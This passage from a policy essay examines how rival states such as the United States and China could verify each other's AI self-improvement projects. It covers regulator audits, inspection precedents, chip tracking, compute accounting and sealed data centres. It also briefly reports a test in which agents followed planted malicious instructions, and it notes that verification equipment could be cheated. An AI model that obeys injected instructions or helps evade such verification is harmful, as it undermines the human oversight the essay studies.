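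A captured regulator, one that has come to serve the companies it oversees, is harder to identify because it may have excellent staff and procedures. The auditor could look for officials who expect jobs at the country's leading developer, or compare how the regulator treats the same fault in large and small companies. If small companies must fix a faulty monitor before starting a project and the leading developer gets six months, something is probably wrong. But the regulator could attribute this to real differences between the projects, and the auditor would need evidence from the developers to judge that explanation.

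A regulator may obey its government without leaving any trace in its files. A minister could privately tell the regulator's head to approve one particular project out of 40, while the staff examined the other 39 honestly. An audit of the whole agency would then give it a high score, and other countries would trust the false approval more than they would have without the audit.

Direct inspection could expose an approval that the government ordered its regulator to give, if inspectors saw evidence the government hadn't prepared. But a government that can order its regulator to do something can probably order the developer to as well. It might show inspectors a compliant version of the project and run the real one elsewhere. Inspecting the developer solves more of the problem than auditing the regulator, but the government still controls inspectors' access.

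### How American inspectors reached Chinese auditors

The United States and China have already had a long dispute over whether to rely on a national regulator or inspect companies directly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, an American body, inspects the accountants that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges, but China long refused to let it freely inspect accountants in China. In April 2022 Chinese officials proposed dropping a rule that reserved on-site inspections for Chinese regulators or required foreign regulators to rely on them. GlobalCapital's *False positive* said American regulators had developed "a serious mistrust of their Chinese counterparts" and wanted to do the inspections themselves.

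The Americans had strong leverage because, under a 2020 law, Chinese companies could lose their American listings if the board could not inspect their auditors for three years in a row. In August 2022 China agreed that the board could choose which firms and audits to inspect. More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, and in December the board announced that it had received full access for the first time. In seven of the eight audits it examined, the auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their conclusions. The board said such results were not unexpected in a first inspection.

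The case is encouraging because China accepted American inspectors, who did not rely on Chinese officials' findings. As with the C919, China had a commercial reason to let them in. However, two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI developer with something to hide could similarly give up foreign customers to avoid inspection, especially if its government paid for the loss.

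### Combining audits with inspections

Trager and colleagues allow for a mix of the two approaches, in which a country can ask the international organisation to monitor its companies. This would suit small countries that can't afford an expert regulator, and it would make their approvals more credible. Hans Blix, when he led the IAEA, compared its inspections with a lift company's and said that a notice signed by the building's owner might be less convincing. But the United States and China have enough experts to manage without this service, and they have the most reason to refuse it.

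They could instead agree to audits of their regulators for ordinary projects and direct inspection of the few largest. The rule for which projects count as large should use something the reviewer can measure, such as computing power, rather than A's own classification. A computing threshold would still miss a small project that discovered a much better training method, so the reviewer would need the right to inspect some projects below the threshold.

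### What happens while they disagree?

Suppose A's regulator approves the three-month project after finding four violations in 500 tests. Two weeks after work begins, the international reviewer repeats the tests and finds 15 violations. A's regulator replies that the reviewer gave the agents unrealistic tools. The regulator and the reviewer might both be honest, but someone has to decide whether the approval still stands.

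Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, A would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself, compared with ten days for an explanation under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If B was still dissatisfied, it could take the complaint to the executive council, but the draft sets no deadline for the council's decision. The council acts only by consensus, so A could also block a ruling against itself if it was a member.

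A panel with one member from A, one from B and three from other countries could decide by majority. Neither rival could block a decision alone, though each would suspect the other of pressuring the neutral members. The agreement would also have to specify what happens if the panel misses its deadline. Otherwise, a side that benefited from delay would have a reason to send documents late.

American and Chinese aviation regulators can take 30 working days to agree on how closely to examine a design because the importer can keep the aircraft out in the meantime. Those six weeks would be nearly half of A's project, and if AI had doubled the pace of research, A would make as much progress in them as it used to make in twelve. Whether the approval stands during the dispute could therefore matter more than the final decision, because if it does, A may have built and copied the new model before the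 panel rules against it.

An automatic stop has costs too. Let p be the probability that the reviewer is right, H the harm from letting a project that breaches the agreement continue during the dispute, and D the cost of stopping one that complies. Stopping is better on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × D

If the reviewer has a 20% chance of being right, a stop is worthwhile when the harm it would prevent is more than four times the harm caused by the delay. That condition is easy to meet if the model might escape control. But A and B would disagree about every number in the formula, so they would need to agree on the rule for stopping before a dispute began.

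A would also worry that B might abuse the rule. B is a few months behind, and three objections that each led to a six-week stop would delay A by more than four months. To prevent this, the agreement could limit how many stops B can request each year and end each stop after ten days unless the panel extends it. The agreement should probably be less strict about the reviewer's own objections, provided that the reviewer's staff can show a failed test.

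The FAA offers a model for a partial stop. In May 2021 it found that Mexico's aviation regulator did not meet ICAO's standards, so Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones. The equivalent for a disputed AI project might be to let agents finish small experiments but forbid large training runs and new permissions. This would block the steps that are hardest to reverse, although A's researchers could still learn a lot from the small experiments.

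### Suspending and restoring trust

A single bad approval doesn't always justify rejecting everything a regulator does. If the 15 violations came from an honest difference in tools, the reviewer could stop relying on that kind of test until both sides agreed on a method. If the regulator had hidden a failed test, the reviewer should suspend its reliance on all that regulator's findings. Because the same officials may have hidden other failures, it should also re-check the approvals of projects still running, beginning with the largest.

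To restore trust, the regulator would have to correct the fault and then pass new checks. ICAO and the FATF both send people to confirm that promised changes have been made. A weak regulator can show that it has hired engineers, and a captured one can replace its leaders. A regulator that followed secret orders would find it much harder to prove that it won't receive more, so the reviewer might need to keep inspecting developers in that country for years.

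The FAA restored Mexico's rating in September 2023, after 28 months. In that time, an AI developer could complete nine consecutive three-month projects. No leading AI state would agree to halt them all because its regulator had failed an audit, so the reviewer would have to examine the projects itself during the suspension. It would need its own experts ready and a right of access that each state had granted when it joined. A state that had agreed only to an audit of its regulator would be unlikely to open its laboratories just after the regulator failed.

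## What independent checks would rival states demand?

When the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear weapons, each counted the other's missiles with satellites and its own inspectors rather than relying on the other's regulators. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how this worked under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked that no truck leaving the gate carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. The inspections lasted thirteen years and covered the factory gates, not the production lines.

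New START, the last of these treaties, took effect in 2011 and limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each side could inspect the other 18 times a year. At a missile base, the inspectors picked a missile, the hosts removed its nose cone and covered the warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. This showed them how many warheads the missile carried without revealing the warheads' design.

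That worked because the treaty limited a number. The computing power in State A's self-improvement project is also a number, so State B might be able to check it without learning how A's models work. But B couldn't use a count to find out whether A's staff understood the changes they approved.

Russia closed its sites to American inspectors in August 2022, saying that Western sanctions had left its own inspectors unable to fly to the United States, get visas or pay for services (*FACTBOX*, from the Russian state news agency TASS). In 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, which also ended the exchange of information (NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*). The State Department still estimated in January 2026 that Russia had not gone far over the limits (CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires*). Satellites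 probably helped with that estimate because silos and submarine bases are easy to see from space, although satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile.

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no new inspections have replaced those it provided for. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set out no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026) and no timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

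The United States and China have even less experience with inspections to build on, because China has never let American inspectors count its nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association reports that the two countries last met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and that China declined to continue the talks because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. An AI inspection system could also break down over Taiwan, as New START's inspections did over Ukraine.

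### Challenge inspections and what states have chosen before

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right on paper. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site on another member's territory, and that member can't refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The host must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, but may cover equipment that has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

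No member has ever demanded such an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states hesitate to accuse a violator with a powerful protector. They suggest that an AI agreement should use automatic triggers instead, so that an unexplained jump in a site's computing activity would lead to an inspection without any government making an accusation. This would help a small country that feared American or Chinese retaliation. But a company's computing activity can also jump when it launches a popular product. The United States or China would also have to agree in advance not to block the inspection.

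A delay of 108 hours would also matter more in AI inspections than in chemical inspections. Chemical residues can stay in pipes and soil for a long time, but an AI company could delete its logs and move a model to another country in an afternoon, so inspectors would need equipment that had been recording before they arrived.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues also looked at who did the checking, using data on 99 ways of checking compliance in 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In two-country treaties, the parties used their own inspectors 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an international institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. These institutions relied on remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

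The comparison comes from a two-day research event and describes what states chose, not how well it worked. Still, it suggests that in a bilateral deal, the United States and China would each want to send their own inspectors. Other countries would then lack the kind of reassurance they get in Argentina and Brazil, where the IAEA takes its own measurements in addition to ABACC's.

In the data, all ten clauses that protect satellites and other national surveillance from interference came from treaties between two countries. A similar clause for AI could forbid a state to disguise a data centre or hide its electricity use. That would make a rival's own surveillance more useful without letting anyone into the state's buildings.

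### Testing released models

A's longer file contained five claims, about AI's share of the research, the pace of progress, the model's abilities, human approval and the absence of other such projects. If the company releases its model, B won't need A's help to test the claim about the model's abilities.

The United States already tests Chinese models itself. In September 2025, its testing institute, CAISI, published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and found that they trailed leading American models on nearly every test. It also found that agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and judged it the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American models.

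Chinese officials could reasonably ask whether an office of the US Commerce Department is a fair judge of American companies' competitors. But DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough chips can therefore repeat the tests. China is less able to test the best American models, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep their weights private and do not offer their services in China.

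This check is ready now, but it misses the models that matter most for AI self-improvement. A's company could use a model internally for months before releasing it, or release only a weaker version. B would also not learn who approved the research, and could only use release dates to guess how fast the research was going.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Public information can help B decide whether A has left something out. An IAEA database collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day, and the agency's analysts then check them by hand. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 of the agency's tools and rates an AI version of this database as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without any government's consent. The paper rates a scheme in which developers volunteer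 extra information as moderately feasible, since it depends on their goodwill.

A gap in published research can sometimes point to secret work. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. AI companies already keep much of their research private, so a similar gap would be weaker evidence today.

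Spies and whistleblowers could supply evidence on all five claims, including whether people really review what agents do. A former employee might reveal that staff had approved a week's changes in one click. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and colleagues, treats whistleblower programmes as simple enough to start now. But their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

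AI self-improvement makes the first of those conditions harder to meet, because the more of its research A automates, the fewer people there are who could report a secret project. If each person on the project independently has a 1% chance of reporting it during a year, the chance that at least one of 200 people does so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If agents do most of the work and only 20 people are involved, the chance falls to about 18%.

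Even a truthful report may be hard for B to use. If B shows the other countries what a source inside A's laboratory said, A may identify the source, but if B keeps the details secret, the other countries have to trust B. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think evidence from people is less suitable as the main support for an agreement, though states could quickly set up programmes to collect it alongside other checks. A's government could also undermine interviews by telling employees what to say.

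### Counting chips

B could also try to track A's AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this over looking mainly for secret data centres. Companies can split a training run among several sites, so that no single building looks large enough to host it, and a well-hidden site may escape notice. But only a few companies make advanced chips, so an inspector could count the chips as they leave the factory and follow them from there.

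The two governments would first have to agree on how many chips A already has. Krawec suggests that companies report every chip and other important piece of hardware in each data centre, much as nuclear plants list their material. Any missing chips would then need an explanation, such as a sale or breakdown, that the inspector could check. Krawec rates this reporting as not very feasible for now, because no international body has the power to demand the lists.

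Future chips might be able to prove roughly where they are. Several servers around the world would each send the chip a signal and time its reply. If a reply came back within 10 milliseconds, the chip could be no more than 1,500 km from that server, because nothing travels faster than light. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so older chips would probably need replacing or extra hardware.

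Chip accounting mainly tests the claim that A has no other project, because A would need hardware to run one. It can also show whether the declared project has as much computing power as A's regulator found. But a count can't show what the chips are doing, and it can miss gaming chips, the best of which Harack and colleagues describe as nearly as capable as specialised AI chips.

The United States already has partial information about China's chips because it licenses the sale of some of them. On 16 November 2026 it further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres, according to The Straits Times. Even an accurate count of the chips inside China would miss those rented abroad. China is also building its own chips, which the United States can't track through export licences, and China has no similar way to count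 American chips. A mutual count would need an agreement that neither side has signed.

### Inspecting data centres

Inspectors can check a list of chips by visiting the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could start immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors would count the chips, match serial numbers with factory records, and install cameras to show whether anyone removed hardware after the visit.

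This would test whether A's regulator had correctly reported the size of the project. Inspectors might also compare electricity use with the declared work, although high use could come from either training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Physical changes could limit what chips can be used for. Scher and Thiergart describe connecting 128 chips closely together while restricting how much data the group can exchange with the outside. The group could still answer users' requests, which need little outside traffic. But it couldn't efficiently join other groups to train a large model, because the groups would have to exchange updates constantly. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code.

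This would restrict training much more than the rest of AI self-improvement. Agents that write code and plan experiments use a model that has already been trained, and a group of 128 chips could run many of them. B would know that A's data centre wasn't part of a large training run, but agents running there might still be designing the next one.

### Checking what the chips are running

B would learn much more if it could check the computations themselves. One method is to account for all the chips' time. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If A can prove how 6.9 million of those hours were used, 300,000 remain unexplained. An Nvidia H100 chip can plausibly perform roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, so the unexplained time is enough for about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than half of a training run of 10²⁴. A couldn't have hidden such a run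 at that site that month, but it could have hidden about 400 experiments of 10²¹ operations each.

B would still need evidence for A's account of the 6.9 million hours it did explain. A could save the code, data and intermediate results of each job, and a reviewer could pick some jobs and rerun parts of them. If the results didn't match, A would have to explain the difference. Repeating the same AI calculation may give slightly different results even if A's records are accurate, so engineers would have to control or allow for this variation.

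B would also want to know that A hadn't invented the records. Cryptographic commitments could help if trusted hardware produced them during the original work. A commitment is a short code calculated from a file. B can't reconstruct the file from the code, but if A later changed even one number in the file, the code would stop matching. A could keep its model secret while the project ran, then prove that the model in the test was the one that had done the research.

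*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes three kinds of hardware that could supply the evidence:

- **Security features inside AI chips** could record what the chips do. This would give the most detail, but B would have to trust the chip's manufacturer.
- **Network taps** could copy the data passing between chips, so that a computer could compare it with the declared work. Companies could add some versions to existing data centres.
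- **Sensors** could measure things like electricity use. These would help show whether the declared jobs added up to everything the chips had done.

These checks could test whether A trained the approved model with the approved amount of computing power and whether its regulator tested the same model. They could also expose an undeclared project inside a declared data centre. They would do less to show whether people had meaningfully approved the agents' actions. Agents also use websites, databases and other outside tools, and Harack and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have done little work on how to verify such systems. This gap is serious because AI self-improvement relies on agents.

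None of this is ready for use between rivals. In July 2025, Harack and colleagues judged that existing methods could not verify rules about data-centre computations, but thought five years of serious effort could change this. They estimated that engineers might build and install equipment outside the chips within several months of focused work, while new chips would take years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives a similarly hopeful assessment, but predicts that cheats could get round both kinds of equipment until researchers make substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart also thought most of the methods they reviewed needed years of development. These reports are not fully independent, since Scher contributed to two of them and another researcher, Miles Brundage, to a different two.

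### Inspectors inside the developer

The most direct check would be to put inspectors in A's company. They could read internal measurements of research speed, question staff, test an unreleased model, and watch people decide whether to accept an agent's work. Their findings could test the first four claims in A's file, including the claim about human approval, which evidence from chips and cables can barely test.

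METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can already do such checks when a company invites them, though METR couldn't publish much of its best evidence. A Chinese inspector at an American company, or an American inspector at a Chinese one, would face much stricter limits on what they could read. Even unlimited access to one company wouldn't reveal a project at another.

Good inspectors may be hard to find. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers at leading AI companies. They also note that chemical inspectors can still use much the same methods as in 1997, while AI inspectors would have to revise theirs every six to 24 months. A reviewer could end up with inspectors who don't understand what they are looking at, or who learn the job and then leave to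 work for a company they inspected.

### How much would an inspector learn?

An AI inspector might be able to carry away a copy of the model being inspected, which a nuclear inspector can't do with an enrichment plant. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive. Someone who stole it could run it almost immediately, without repeating the research or paying for the training.

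A stolen method might be worth even more, because a competitor could use it to improve every future model. An expert who saw that A's company had found a way to train models with half the computing power might remember the idea without copying anything.

The simplest remedy is to let inspectors examine the evidence only on A's premises, using A's computers and without taking copies. The IAEA already accepts this for sensitive plant designs. It would help protect the weights, but inspectors would still remember what they saw. B would also have reason to doubt what they saw, because a computer that A controls could show them falsified records.

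Jointly built equipment could reduce both risks. The two governments might agree on the design of a network tap that reports only whether A's work matches its declaration, but B would still fear that A had rigged it to give false reports, and A would fear that B had rigged it to collect A's secrets. Harack and colleagues say it is practically impossible to verify the full structure of the most advanced chips without destroying them, so they suggest simpler devices that the two sides could make together in an older kind of chip factory. Each side could also pick finished devices at random and take them apart, though this wouldn't catch changes made after installation.

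A more ambitious remedy is a sealed data centre that both countries build and guard. Country A would send encrypted files there, country B would send secret tests, and the machines would release only the results. The machines could also use A's earlier commitments to confirm that it had sent the right model. Neither country would see what the other sent, so A couldn't prepare its model for B's tests and B couldn't copy the model.

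B could still misuse the tests. Even if each test reveals only "pass" or "fail", B might disguise a question such as "does this company use a particular training method?" as a safety test, and a single answer could be valuable. B couldn't steal the model this way, because a thousand tests can reveal at most a thousand bits, while a trillion one-byte weights contain eight trillion. To guard against disguised questions, A would want a way to check what the tests measured without seeing the tests themselves. Harack and colleagues list this as an area for further research.

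The sealed data centre would also be an exceptional target for spies, since it would hold secrets from both sides. If it were in A or B, the host government could seize it during a crisis. A third country might be more acceptable, but both sides would have to trust its police and refrain from bribing the centre's staff. Scher and Thiergart say that some Nvidia chips can already run approved code without revealing the data, but they doubt that the chips could withstand a determined attack by a government. China would also have to trust an American chip designer.

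States could make all these remedies easier by keeping AI data centres away from secret military equipment, as Harack and colleagues recommend. A government could then let inspectors into a data centre without worrying that they might see that equipment. Either country could start doing this without a treaty.

### Projects that A does not declare

Most of these checks start from something A has declared. An undeclared project is harder to find because A's records of what it did can't prove that it did nothing else. B would have to rule out secret work in known data centres, where accounting for the chips' time would help, and secret data centres, which chip tracking, satellite images and whistleblowers would help to find.

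Inspectors looking for thousands of chips would miss some important AI research. The usual hope is that a serious project is too big to hide, since it needs thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concentrates on projects that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller work. But in 2017 Google researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and trained the larger of their two main versions on eight chips in three and a half days.

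If a secret group in A found another improvement like that, A could train a much better model with the same declared hardware. AI agents might make such discoveries more often by trying many ideas in small experiments. Progress also makes any fixed limit on hardware less useful. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a project that needs 8,000 chips today would need only 1,000 in two years.

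Some methods that help small models do little for big ones, so A would eventually need a large training run to find out whether an idea from a small experiment works in a large model, and B could watch for that run. But A could test its secret idea in a large run that its regulator had already approved for another purpose. To catch this, the reviewer would have to compare the code of the actual run with the approved version, which the sealed data centre could do.

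A second reply is specific to AI self-improvement. Unlike human researchers, AI researchers need chips to think. If one chip could run five agents, the roughly 30,000 agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform would need 6,000 chips, not counting any used for experiments. A good chip-tracking system would probably detect a secret operation of that size. But 500 agents would need only 100 chips, and nobody knows how much they could achieve.

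B could also check whether A's released models were improving much faster than its declared research could explain, which would give B a reason to ask questions. A could avoid this by keeping its best model secret, but it would give up some of the money and influence that a better product would bring. A government that wanted only a military advantage might accept that loss.

These replies make a large secret project risky, but they don't rule out a small one. B can realistically get, at most, a limit on how big a hidden project could be. Whether that is enough depends on how much a small project can do, which would change as agents improved and needed fewer chips.

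### Which checks suit which relationship?

No states have yet negotiated such checks for AI, so the table below is an inference from this evidence. "Allies" are countries like the United States and Britain, which already share intelligence. "Wary partners" are countries that suspect each other but want to cooperate, as Argentina and Brazil did around 1990. The last column describes what rivals like the United States and China would probably need before they believed each other's findings, including some things nobody can yet provide.

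| Check | Allies | Wary partners | Rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of released models | Share methods and results | Repeat some of each other's tests | Run their own tests on every important release |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Share warnings; let staff report to either regulator | Let staff report safely to the international reviewer | Use their own intelligence; let the reviewer interview staff |
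| Chip accounting | Accept the regulator's list, with occasional checks | Compare the list with import and factory records | Count existing chips and track new ones from the factory |
| Data-centre inspection | Make occasional joint visits | Make routine visits and install cameras | Add short-notice visits, including to undeclared sites |
| Checks on what chips are running | Read the developer's logs | Re-run a sample on the developer's premises | Re-run a sample in a sealed, jointly guarded facility (not ready) |
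| Inspectors inside the developer | Let the regulators exchange staff | Send inspectors along with the national regulator | Keep inspectors at the largest projects, perhaps from third countries |
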